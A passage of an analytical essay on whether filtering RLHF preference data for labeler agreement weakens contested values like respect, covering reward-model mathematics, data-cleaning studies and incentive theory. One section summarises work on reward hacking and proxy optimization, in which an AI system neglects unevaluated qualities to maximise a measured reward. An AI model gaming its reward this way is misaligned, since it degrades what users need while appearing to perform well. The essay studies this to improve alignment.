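These are substantial gains, but the models are small and date from 2023. Lin and colleagues found the best trade-off at 50–60% of the data, though the smallest chatbot did best with 40%. They suspect that stricter filtering generally hurt because it taught the reward model too simple a preference. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) had raised a similar concern that pairs with very large differences may contain simple patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues report in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* that other studies are divided, with some favouring pairs with large gaps and others favouring harder pairs.

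Lin and colleagues filtered pairs by a model's scores, not by disagreement between people. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models score the two responses in a pair almost as far apart when people disagree about them as when they agree. If that holds here, many disputed pairs probably passed the filter, and the gains are weak evidence about whether removing human disagreement helps. Lin and colleagues also kept the proportion of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs fixed, so that the filter could not shrink one category more than the other. A builder could protect care or dignity in the same way, but only if the dataset identifies which pairs are about them.

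In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove errors while keeping differences of opinion. They scored the reply pairs in HH-RLHF with eight highly ranked reward models. For 7% of the pairs, all eight models gave the higher score to the reply that the original labeler had rejected, and for another 19%, five to seven did. Three people then judged 160 of the pairs again and explained their answers, with the option of calling both replies good or both bad.

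The researchers examined the cases where a majority of the three people agreed with all eight models that the original label was wrong, and attributed 64% of them to plain mistakes. In one case, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities, but the labeler preferred a reply that suggested board games again.

Mistakes explained only 2% of the cases where the three people disagreed. Nearly all the rest came from personal taste, different criteria, or different ideas of how good a reply must be. At least among careful labelers, discarding disagreements to remove errors would mostly remove differences of judgment, and it would keep any mistake that several labelers shared.

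The team's cleaned dataset, HH-Clean, reverses the labels that all eight models disagreed with and keeps the subjective disputes. It drops the harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agreed with the label, because both replies in such pairs were often bad. This removes 31% of the harmlessness section, or roughly 13,000 pairs. A Llama 3 model trained on HH-Clean won or tied in 77 of 100 comparisons with a model trained on the original data, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also predicted preferences with 83% accuracy, against 72% for the other model. However, each model was apparently tested on its own version of the test set, and the cleaned version is probably easier.

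Neither team's tests would be likely to reveal a lost value. Suppose 5 of the 100 prompts for HH-Clean came from people in distress, and cleaning the data made the replies to all five colder. The rate of wins and ties would fall by at most 5 points, which is about the size of the random error with so few prompts. GPT-4o might not even rate the warmer replies higher. Lin and colleagues used 512 prompts, but worse replies to 5% of them would still be hard to see within an overall gain of 10 points. They reported helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and both improved, but a reply to a bereaved user can be helpful and harmless and still cold.

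The judges may also have had the same preferences as the models that cleaned the data. Yeh and colleagues note that reward models like theirs typically learn from datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose scores come from GPT-4, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025). GPT-4o may therefore have preferred HH-Clean partly because that dataset's labels were closer to GPT-4's judgments. *When Data is the Algorithm* uses a reward model to identify labels in HelpSteer and UltraFeedback that may be wrong. This can catch mistakes, but if the reward model has failed to learn a value, it may "correct" the human labels that express it.

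### The argument from legitimacy

Someone might accept that filters remove some disputes about values and still think it right to use them. They could argue that if three of five labelers think a doctor may help a patient to die, that doesn't give a company the authority to teach the view to hundreds of millions of users. By this argument, the ETHICS team was right to leave out mercy killing.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel developed a well-known version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that because people hold different moral beliefs, developers should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their differences, rather than for the one true moral theory to build into machines. One way to find such principles is through what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different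 religions and philosophies support the same principles, each for their own reasons. Gabriel discusses human rights as a possible example.

This is a strong argument about principles, but it doesn't justify discarding individual pairs of replies. All five labelers in the grieving-user example would probably agree that a chatbot should treat a bereaved person with respect. They disagree only about which reply does so. A filter that drops the pair removes an example of a principle they all share. A builder who wants to rely on shared values should look for agreement on principles and expect people to disagree about how to apply them.

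Labelers can also agree without any overlapping consensus. Five people of similar age, education and religion may give the same answer because of their shared background, so their agreement does not show that others would accept it. To find out, a builder would have to ask people whose beliefs differ, as Anthropic tried to do in its experiment with public input.

Agreement is also a poor guide to importance. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should spell a user's name correctly, but far fewer agree on how frank it should be with someone who is dying. If a builder ranks training examples by agreement, the spelling examples will rank above the ones about frankness, even though frankness matters much more to the dying person.

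Leaving a dispute out of the data also doesn't make a model neutral. The chatbot still has to begin its reply to the grieving user with either condolences or the deadline. If no examples cover the case, its choice will depend on the rest of its training. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in an AI judge used by WildBench, a test that uses real users' requests. Of the 50 prompts they expected to be most divisive, 21 involved a dispute over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge favoured the reply that complied in all 21.

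Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability. A developer may reasonably decide that its model should refuse any request that some people consider unsafe, and the test would penalise that choice. Discarding disagreements makes sense here, because a test that picks one winner per item should only include items with a clear winner. This reasoning doesn't extend to training, where the model has to learn some way of handling the request.

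The legitimacy argument is strongest against letting a few labelers decide contested questions by majority vote. It favours a process that the people affected have more reason to accept, such as publishing a principle they can challenge. Whoever runs that process will need to know where people disagree and why, so the builder has good reason to keep the disputed items even if the model never trains on them.

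### When the minority knows more

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) argues that disagreement can also improve knowledge. It describes an evaluator who sees a privacy risk in a model's output because they know of other datasets that could be combined with it. Colleagues who don't know of those datasets see nothing wrong, so a majority vote would discard the one correct judgment as an outlier.

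Disagreement can be informative even when a question has a factual answer. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of medical experts who disagree over how to label clinical data, and they therefore reject the common view that disagreement is worth keeping only in subjective tasks. Knowing that people disagreed is also useful because it should make anyone less confident in a system trained on the resulting labels. A builder can publish the individual answers even after choosing a single label for training.

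Fazelpour and Fleisher do not want to preserve every minority opinion. They expect disagreement to be most useful when a task is complex or uncertain, or when it requires knowledge that people gain from their own circumstances. In routine tasks, differences in background may matter little. They also warn against assuming that anyone from a marginalised group is an expert on its problems. They say people gain this expertise by thinking critically with others about the group's situation, and outsiders can gain it too. They suggest working with community leaders and advocacy groups instead of just recruiting more labelers from a demographic group. However, an advocacy group may represent only some of the people it speaks for.

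Many of the benefits they describe also depend on people exchanging reasons, whereas labelers usually work alone. A dissenting label without an explanation could come from special knowledge or a misclick, and keeping it in the dataset doesn't help anyone tell which. Asking for reasons is feasible, since the labelers of HelpSteer3-Preference already write a sentence or two about each choice, but the rule for keeping their judgments uses only the scores.

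### How to tell the cases apart

Before examining individual disagreements, a builder can ask whether the task should produce agreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is an error. Labeling what a picture shows can follow clear guidelines, but some cases remain ambiguous. Deciding whether a text is sexist requires people to use their own beliefs and experience, and no guideline can fully define what counts as sexist.

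Kraus and Kroll repeat a warning about forcing agreement on the last kind of task. Researchers who classified television programmes by violence focused so much on agreement that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Their labelers agreed well, but few viewers would have grouped the two shows together.

When people disagree about an item, there are four main possibilities, and each requires different evidence:

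| Cause | Evidence for it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The labeler reports a slip on seeing the item again, or gives a reason that is factually wrong | Correct or drop that judgment and keep the item |
| Vague instructions | Labelers' reasons show that they answered different questions, and a clearer question brings new labelers into agreement | Rewrite the question and label the item again |
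| No opinion | The same person's answers change when the item is repeated or trivially reworded, or people choose "no preference" when they can | Drop the judgment or record a tie |
| Conflict of values | People on each side understand both replies, repeat their answers and give relevant reasons, and a clearer question doesn't end the dispute | Keep the judgments and decide the model's policy separately |

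It makes sense to check for a conflict of values last, because identifying one depends partly on ruling out the other three explanations. A small pilot, which Kraus and Kroll recommend, can expose vague instructions before the builder pays for thousands of labels. If labelers' reasons show that some took "helpful" to mean informative and others comforting, the builder can ask about the two qualities separately.

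Asking labelers the same question twice helps distinguish those with no opinion from those with opposing ones. Suppose ten labelers split six to four over which reply is kinder, and the builder asks them again a week later. If they were all answering at random, about five would repeat their earlier answer, and there would be about a 1% chance of nine or more doing so. If nine do, most of them probably have a stable preference, unless they just remember what they said.

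Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking each labeler's consistency by repeating 5–8% of their items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a labeling budget of $5,000. But someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will pass this check. To find differences in interpretation, they recommend interviewing 10 to 20 labelers and comparing how different groups answer. These steps are part of a fuller set of checks that adds at least 50% to the cost.

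A clearer question can also create agreement without changing anyone's mind, as when a codebook tells labelers that a kind reply mentions the loss first. The builder can check for this by asking the people who changed their answers which reply they personally find kinder. If they still pick their original choice, they are only following the codebook's rule, and the disagreement remains.

It's impractical to examine every disputed item this way, but a builder can examine a random sample before deciding what to do with the rest. If a dataset has 5,000 disputed pairs, and a sample of 100 contains 80 disputes about length, unclear prompts or labeling mistakes and 20 about values, dropping all the disputed pairs would remove about 1,000 conflicts of values. The builder could instead use labelers' reasons to identify the disputes about length and drop only those.

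In the example of the grieving user, the labelers on both sides would probably make the same choice a week later and give relevant reasons for it, so the builder should keep all five judgments. The builder still has to decide how the chatbot should reply, perhaps by having it match the tone of the user's message.

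## How does a reward model turn contested values into weak ones?

A builder who keeps all five judgments about the grieving user may still end up with a model that gives kindness little weight, because of how training converts judgments into scores. Filtering and optimisation can add to this effect. Most of the mathematics is settled, but it is less clear how closely real training matches its assumptions.

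### From a share of people to a score

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard account of this training. The Bradley–Terry formula says that labelers choose reply A over reply B with probability

P = exp(*r*A) / (exp(*r*A) + exp(*r*B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

where *r*A and *r*B are the two scores and *d* is the gap between them. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share *p* of labelers chose A, the average loss is −*p* ln P − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − P). Its slope with respect to *d* is P − *p*, so the loss is lowest where P equals *p*, and the gap is then

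*d* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If 95% of labelers prefer the more accurate of two replies, the reward gap between them is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. If 65% prefer the more respectful of two replies, the gap is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. Accuracy therefore counts for almost five times as much as respect, only because labelers agreed about it more. This can be proved for cases where there are plenty of judgments and the reward model is flexible enough to fit them.

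The chatbot then learns from these scores, usually through training that raises its average score but penalises it for drifting away from the model it started as. A number β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best chatbot under this rule multiplies the original odds of A over B by exp(*d*/β). Suppose the chatbot was originally equally likely to give either reply, and the scores for accuracy and respect add up. The table shows how often it would give the reply described in each column.

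| β | More accurate, equally respectful | More respectful, equally accurate | More respectful but less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 65% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 78% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 99.8% | almost 0% |

The middle column is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis. When respect doesn't conflict with anything else, even a gap of 0.62 makes the chatbot respectful nearly all the time, as long as the penalty is small. A low score does harm when respect conflicts with something people agree about more, and that harm grows as optimisation gets stronger.

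### What the share leaves out

Agreement among labelers is a poor guide to how much an improvement matters, and so is the score gap between two responses. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice. Labelers would almost unanimously prefer both changes, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives them the same score gap.

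They also prove that no training method that learns only which reply is better, not by how much, can always find the best model. Suppose one model fixes the medical error and another polishes the style of the other two answers. The second model does better on two of the three prompts, but the first is far better overall if the medical fix is worth 100 and each polish 0.2. The theorem concerns a single person's preferences, such as the developer's, so the problem can arise even without disagreement between people.

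Disagreement among users adds to the bias. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this kind of training amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. It gives the example of a chatbot that advises students in the United States on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users each gain 1 point when the chatbot leaves the grant out, and the other 20% each lose 20 points. Users lose an average of 3.2 points when the grant is left out, but the reward model still scores leaving it out higher, by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

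If one person compared the same replies many times, and chose as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the scores would show how much that person valued each reply. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this stops working when the comparisons come from many people with different preferences. The scores then describe a "mythical user" who may resemble none of them. Suppose, in their model, that 99.3% of the time people choose a reply they value as highly as possible over one they don't value at all. Even then, no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average benefit. That figure is for the worst possible population, and the result may be much better for real ones.

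Whether 0.62 is the wrong score for respect depends on why only 65% of labelers chose the more respectful reply. If the other 35% had equally strong reasons for their choice, a small gap is a fair compromise. If they hardly cared, while the 65% cared a great deal, the gap is too small.

The labelers may also have missed the cues, which is the likely problem with a diffuse value. Suppose that 95% of people would prefer the more respectful reply after reading the whole conversation, but that labelers who see a single exchange get 30% of their judgments backwards. The recorded share is then 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 68%, and the gap falls from 2.94 to 0.75. A value that is hardly contested therefore gets almost the same score as a contested one.

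Applying these formulas to real datasets involves some guesswork. Where a pair has only one judgment, the reward model has to estimate the share from similar-looking pairs. If it can distinguish an insult to a bereaved person from a brusque answer about spreadsheets, it may learn a wide gap for the insult and a narrow one for the brusque answer. If it lumps them together, it learns a gap somewhere in between for both. Experiments are needed to find out which happens.

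Some builders also ask labelers how much better one reply is than the other. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes three ways to use the answers. For Llama 2, Meta required a wider score gap where the preference was stronger. The HelpSteer2 team multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference. Others convert each level of strength into a probability, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which correspond to score gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. *Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that people choose such numbers by hand, without a theory of how labelers use the scale. Still, these methods give a labeler who feels strongly about respect some way to show it.

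Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to turn one reply into the other, collecting more than 25,000 judgments. The labelers said this took 6–10% longer than choosing between the replies. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less error than a model trained on choices alone. This shows that the amounts contain a signal, because a model can't learn to predict pure noise. It is weaker evidence that ordinary scores misjudge importance, since a model trained on payments has an advantage at predicting payments. The payments were also hypothetical. And the method puts everyone's answers on the same scale, so a person who cares more about everything gets no extra weight.

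### What an agreement filter does to the numbers

Now suppose a dataset starts with 1,000 pairs that differ in accuracy and 1,000 that differ in respect. Five labelers judge each pair independently, and the builder keeps it if at least four agree. The chance that a pair survives is

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)⁵ + 5(1 − *p*)⁴*p*

About 98% of accuracy pairs are kept (*p* = 0.95), but only about 48% of respect pairs are (*p* = 0.65). Starting from 1,000 of each, that leaves 977 accuracy pairs and 482 respect pairs, so an even split becomes roughly 67 to 33.

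The labels on the surviving pairs have changed too, so this is a less clear demonstration of legibility bias than it looks. The next table shows the share of training labels that favour the more accurate or more respectful reply, and the score gap that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for each share.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy: share | Accuracy: gap | Respect: share | Respect: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
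| Every labeler's answer | 95% | 2.94 | 65% | 0.62 |
| Majority answer, all pairs | 99.9% | 6.76 | 76% | 1.18 |
| Majority answer, at least four agree | 99.997% | 10.39 | 89% | 2.07 |

Filtering leaves fewer examples of respect but makes people look much more decided about it, so the gap for respect more than triples. In theory, the gap for accuracy grows by about the same factor, so accuracy still counts for about five times as much as respect. In practice, training may well stop long before any gap reaches 10. Respect could then count for more relative to accuracy than it did before filtering, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

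Compression requires the individual answers, or at least one random answer per pair. Combined scores preserve neither, which may help explain why the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on them separated the responses in strongly divided pairs almost as much as those in unanimous ones.

*PADMÉ* (2026), a method of generating test pairs for systems that evaluate AI agents, is a real case in which filtering made labels look more decided. Its filters tended to drop pairs on which three people had split, so agreement rose among the pairs that were left. But the people had not been noticeably surer of their answers on those pairs, and their average confidence was still only 1.51 out of 2. (The filters removed 36 pairs at one stage and 10 at another, too few to detect a small difference in confidence.)

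Having fewer examples doesn't by itself bias what a model learns. If a builder deleted 518 of the 1,000 respect pairs at random and kept one labeler's answer for each of the rest, the expected gap would still be about 0.62, but the margin of error would be about 0.19 instead of 0.13. Fewer examples do lower the weight if training also penalises large scores, because less data offsets the penalty. A large network may also fail to learn a rare pattern. Both effects are reasonable guesses about practice and don't follow from the Bradley–Terry formula.

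The 48% figure also depends on all respect pairs being equally divisive. If half of them had 95% support and the other half 35%, the average would still be 65%, but 73% of the pairs would pass the filter. Two-thirds of those would come from the half with 95% support. A filter like this mostly changes which examples of respect the model is trained on, because it keeps more of the insults than of the cases where tact is difficult.

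### The missing exchange rate

Pairs of replies in which two values conflict are especially useful because they show how much of one value people would give up for the other. They are also likely to divide labelers. Anyone who cares about both values will choose a reply that is better in every way, but if one reply is more accurate and the other more respectful, people who weigh accuracy and respect differently may choose differently.

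Suppose we can rate each reply from 0 to 3 for accuracy and for respect, and its overall score is accuracy + *w* × respect. The exchange rate *w* is how many points of accuracy one point of respect is worth. Five labelers compare the following replies.

| First reply | Second reply | Votes | Exchange rates that fit the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 3, respect 2 | Accuracy 1, respect 2 | 5–0 | Any |
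| Accuracy 2, respect 3 | Accuracy 2, respect 1 | 5–0 | Any above 0 |
| Accuracy 3, respect 3 | Accuracy 2, respect 1 | 5–0 | Any above 0 |
| Accuracy 3, respect 1 | Accuracy 2, respect 3 | 2–3 | Above 0.5 |
| Accuracy 3, respect 1 | Accuracy 1, respect 2 | 3–2 | Below 2 |

With all five pairs, *w* must lie between 0.5 and 2. If the builder keeps only pairs on which at least four labelers agree, the last two pairs are dropped, and any positive *w* fits the rest. A reward model with *w* = 0.1 and another with *w* = 10 would both get every remaining pair right. But on the fourth pair, the first model would give 3.1 to the more accurate reply and 2.3 to the more respectful one, while the second would give them 13 and 32. You can't tell from the filtered data which model is better, and a test set filtered the same way would not reveal the difference.

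We would get these votes if two labelers had an exchange rate of 0.4, one had a rate of 1, and two had a rate of 2.5. No single value of *w* represents all of them. The conflicts at least show that people differ and roughly where the middle is.

A filter won't remove every conflict. All five of these labelers would give up one point of respect for three of accuracy, or one point of accuracy for three of respect. If the dataset contains such lopsided pairs, the filter keeps them, and *w* must be between a third and 3. The filter therefore leaves the exchange rate completely undetermined only if it removes every conflict. Otherwise, it makes the rate less precise. Rules that keep only strong preferences probably have a similar effect, since people are less likely to call a reply "much better" when its advantages and drawbacks nearly cancel out.

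If a dataset keeps each labeler's answer, the Bradley–Terry formula can produce an exchange rate between two values even without any conflicts between them. In the earlier example, a difference in respect was worth 0.62 and a difference in accuracy 2.94, so *w* would be about 0.21. But no labeler has compared the two values, so the figure only reflects how consistently people recognised each one when it appeared alone. I think this is the argument's most direct example of legibility being treated as importance, and data from conflicts could correct it.

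Researchers who design choice surveys tend to remove the questions that an agreement filter would keep. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data*, study surveys that ask travellers to choose between routes with different times and costs. An option is dominant if it is at least as good as the others in every respect, such as a route that is both faster and cheaper. Most analysts remove questions with a dominant option because they think the answers contain no information. Health researchers also avoid these questions. *Using discrete choice experiments to measure preferences* gives the example of a dominant clinic with round-the-clock service, same-day appointments and no charge, and *Patient preferences for key organizational features of primary cardiovascular care in Quebec* kept dominant options out of its questions.

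Some surveys check whether respondents are paying attention by including a question with one clearly better option. A Danish study of travel time made this the sixth of its nine questions and dropped everyone who didn't choose the better option. A dataset builder could likewise use pairs on which labelers all agree to test the labelers, and rely on pairs on which they disagree to learn what people value.

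Real conflicts may be scarce even before anyone filters the data. Bliemer and colleagues calculate that when two options vary in two respects, each with four levels, only 28% of the possible questions involve a trade-off. Chatbot replies don't vary at random, so the figure for a preference dataset could be quite different. The team also found that dominant options mainly distort the estimated scale, because people choose them more consistently than their other choices would predict. A suitable model can correct for this without discarding any answers.

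### When optimisation sacrifices what it doesn't measure

So far respect has had a low score, but the chatbot has still had some reason to be respectful. Economists have studied the more extreme case, in which a reward leaves something out completely. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

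In the model, a teacher divides effort between a task that the school can measure and one that it can't. If the teacher doesn't mind uncertain pay, the best bonus per unit of the measured task is

bonus = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the school gains from a little more of the measured and the unmeasured task. *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the teacher does more of it, and *C*₁₂ is how much harder it gets when the teacher does more of the measured one. If *B*₁, *B*₂ and *C*₂₂ are all 1, the best bonus is 1 when the tasks don't affect each other (*C*₁₂ is 0), 0.5 when *C*₁₂ is 0.5, and 1.5 when *C*₁₂ is −0.5. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call the tasks substitutes when effort on one makes the other harder, and complements when it makes the other easier. With complements, rewarding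 the measured task also helps the unmeasured one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a client who hires a building contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without any of these unmeasured qualities, and every hour spent on punctuality is taken from them, the client should pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time. This assumes the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the client wishes. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to that willingness would be whatever kindness it learned from ordinary text before preference training. This is only an analogy, since a chatbot has no wage and no dislike of work.

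*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the theory to AI. It assumes that an AI system divides limited effort among several qualities, that evaluation covers only some of them, and that the system responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what its developers want. It proves that the unevaluated qualities never get more effort than they should, and usually get less.

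The overall loss can be modest. Suppose accuracy and respect matter equally, each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the system gives equal weight to the developers' aims and to an evaluation that rewards only accuracy. Accuracy then has a weight of 1 and respect 0.5, so the system spends 80% of its effort on accuracy instead of 50%. Respect ends up 37% lower than it would be with an even split, but the total value of the two is only 5% lower. A developer who tracked only overall quality could easily miss the change.

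Wang and Huang also say that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its reward is less than its true importance. This isn't always true, because effort depends on how the weights compare. If the evaluation in this example undervalued accuracy at 0.8, the weights would be 0.9 and 0.5, and accuracy would still get 76% of the effort. For the same reason, the effect of a low score for respect depends on how it compares with the scores for other qualities.

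*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that maximises a proxy for what people want. People care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better, but the proxy includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so lowering any one makes room to raise another. If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, so it would not have finished.

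Suppose, for example, that a reply's value is its accuracy plus its respect, and that the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best reply has about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1. A machine that maximises accuracy alone ends with 10 for accuracy and 0 for respect, for a total of 10.

In a second theorem, the omitted attribute can fall much further. The theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction always leads to something impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing benefits. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, people's overall welfare then ends up below any given level. Welfare may rise at first, because early gains in the proxy can be worth more than what they displace.

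When we apply this argument to chatbots, its weak point is the assumption that attributes always compete. A condolence takes up space that a short reply might use for facts. But insulting a user doesn't make room for a more accurate reply, so there is little reason to expect optimisation for accuracy to reduce respect that far. Some attributes may improve together, since working out what a bereaved person needs to know probably helps with both accuracy and respect. Wang and Huang accept that effort spent on one quality can improve a related, unmeasured one, though they expect some neglect to remain unless the two are perfectly correlated.

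There is some evidence that preference training involves trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 test examples while training a model with direct preference optimization, Rafailov and colleagues' method for learning from preferences without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. The result doesn't show whether the model sacrificed one value for another or only got some examples wrong.

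Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when omitting attributes from the proxy is harmless. If the machine keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Small changes are also safe if the machine wastes nothing and the proxy includes the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. People can repeat this process as long as they update the proxy before the machine moves too far. Chatbot training penalizes drift from the original model for a loosely similar purpose, but the penalty limits change in general and doesn't protect respect in particular.

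By this reasoning, a proxy that was adequate for an early chatbot can become inadequate for a later one. If a chatbot often gets the deadline for registering a death wrong, correcting that may be the most useful thing training can do. Once it nearly always gets the deadline right, more training on accuracy helps little, and adding a line of condolence may improve its answers more than any further gain on the proxy.

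## Have models been shown to lose values this way?

There is no direct evidence yet that selecting data for agreement makes a chatbot less caring, fair or respectful. To test this directly, researchers would have to train the same model on filtered and unfiltered judgments and compare how the two versions treat people. A few experiments have done part of this. Other studies have looked for missing values in datasets or in models' behaviour, but they did not vary agreement, so their findings have several possible explanations.

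### Summaries with high and low agreement

The cleanest comparison uses summaries rather than conversations. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) started with 64,832 judgments about which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. From the comparisons that several people had judged, they built four training sets of 2,000 each: one with the highest agreement among judges, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

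How much people agreed depended largely on how different the two summaries were. In one comparison, all 22 votes favored a clear summary of a post about dating a married man over a muddled one. In another, 22 votes split evenly between two similar summaries of a question about a road trip. Gooding and Mansoor argue that a model learns only superficial lessons from comparisons as easy as the first.

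The reward model trained on a range of agreement best predicted people's choices in 1,267 new comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor also tested the models on news article summaries that experts had rated for four qualities. The table shows how closely each model's scores followed the experts' ratings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

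| Training comparisons | Factual consistency | Coherence | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Range of agreement | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Random | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.29 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

This looks a lot like legibility bias. The high-agreement model was best at judging whether a summary had its facts right, but it was worse than both mixed models at judging coherence and relevance (whether the summary picks out what is important). Those are also the two qualities on which experts and non-experts disagree substantially.

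The result for factual consistency is shaky, though. The random set had nearly the same mix of agreement as the balanced one, yet the random set scored 0.69 and the balanced set 0.35. If such similar sets can differ that much, the gap between 0.75 and 0.35 may have little to do with agreement. The results for coherence and relevance are a little firmer because both mixed sets did better than the high-agreement one. Even so, each set seems to have had only one reward model, and people disagree much less about the main points of a news article than about kindness.

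Gooding and Mansoor also used each reward model to train a small summariser, and measured how many words and phrases its summaries shared with reference summaries. The balanced set again gave the best results. The high-agreement set did not improve scores on two of the three overlap measures, and the lowest-agreement set did worst. These results support keeping some disputed comparisons but not training on them alone.

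*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to make chatbots more engaging, ran a similar test on replies to real users. Three people judged each pair of replies. The researchers trained separate reward models on only the unanimous pairs, on all labels (including conflicting ones), and on one random label per pair. The models performed about equally well, apparently because they could pick out common patterns from conflicting labels. The researchers add that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement.

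Here the filter did little harm or good, but the test measured only how well the models predicted which reply people found more engaging. A model could score just as well on that test and still have become worse at judging tact. The same limitation applies to evidence that filtering improves reward models, such as the finding in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) that a filter based on two reward models mostly matched human judgment.

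### Toxicity when the disagreement stays in

One experiment followed the effect through to chatbots' replies and measured something close to respect. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five replies to gender-related prompts, many of them hostile, and rated on a five-point scale how toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, helpful and stereotyped each reply was. The definition of toxicity included rudeness and disrespect.

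About three people rated each of the 1,761 replies, and they disagreed about 85% of the time. The team combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used direct preference optimization to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' replies from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score after training. The numbers of ratings are calculated from the size of the dataset and the rate of disagreement.

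| Ratings used for training | Approximate number | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each reply | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority rating of each reply | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating of each reply | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 250 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did and about six times as much as keeping only unanimous ratings did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information and that majority voting and consensus filters weaken training by suppressing minority views.

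I don't think the experiment shows this, because the amount of data varied along with the method of handling disagreement. A model trained on about 250 ratings will probably change less than one trained on 5,475, whether or not the raters agreed. To separate the two effects, the team would also have needed to train models on 250 randomly chosen ratings.

The comparison between averaging and majority voting is fairer because both leave one rating per reply. Averaging reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority voting, and did almost as well as keeping every rating. But averaging also hides disagreement from the model, so its advantage may come from a weakness in the voting rule instead. With three people and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, and the team broke ties at random. If three people rate a reply 1, 2 and 5, the "majority" could be any of these, while the average rounds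 to 3. This would also explain why majority voting did hardly better than using one person's rating.

All seven models were also "uncensored" versions, which will produce unsafe replies that an ordinary chatbot would refuse to write, so there was a lot of toxicity to reduce. Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on only 50 replies, with an average agreement of 85%. The team measured only toxicity in this part of the study, so we don't know whether the way disagreement was handled also affected emotional awareness.

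Another part of the study gives less support to the idea of legibility bias. The team trained some models only on toxicity ratings and others only on ratings of emotional awareness. On a scale from 0 to 1, emotional awareness rose by 0.068 in the first group and 0.083 in the second, which was not a significant difference. The first group therefore became more emotionally aware without any labels for it, perhaps because a less hostile reply usually pays more attention to the user's feelings. GPT-4o-mini may also have given generally pleasant replies better scores for both qualities. But if values often improve together, a dataset could lose most of its labels for one value without much effect on the model.

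### Who the labelers are

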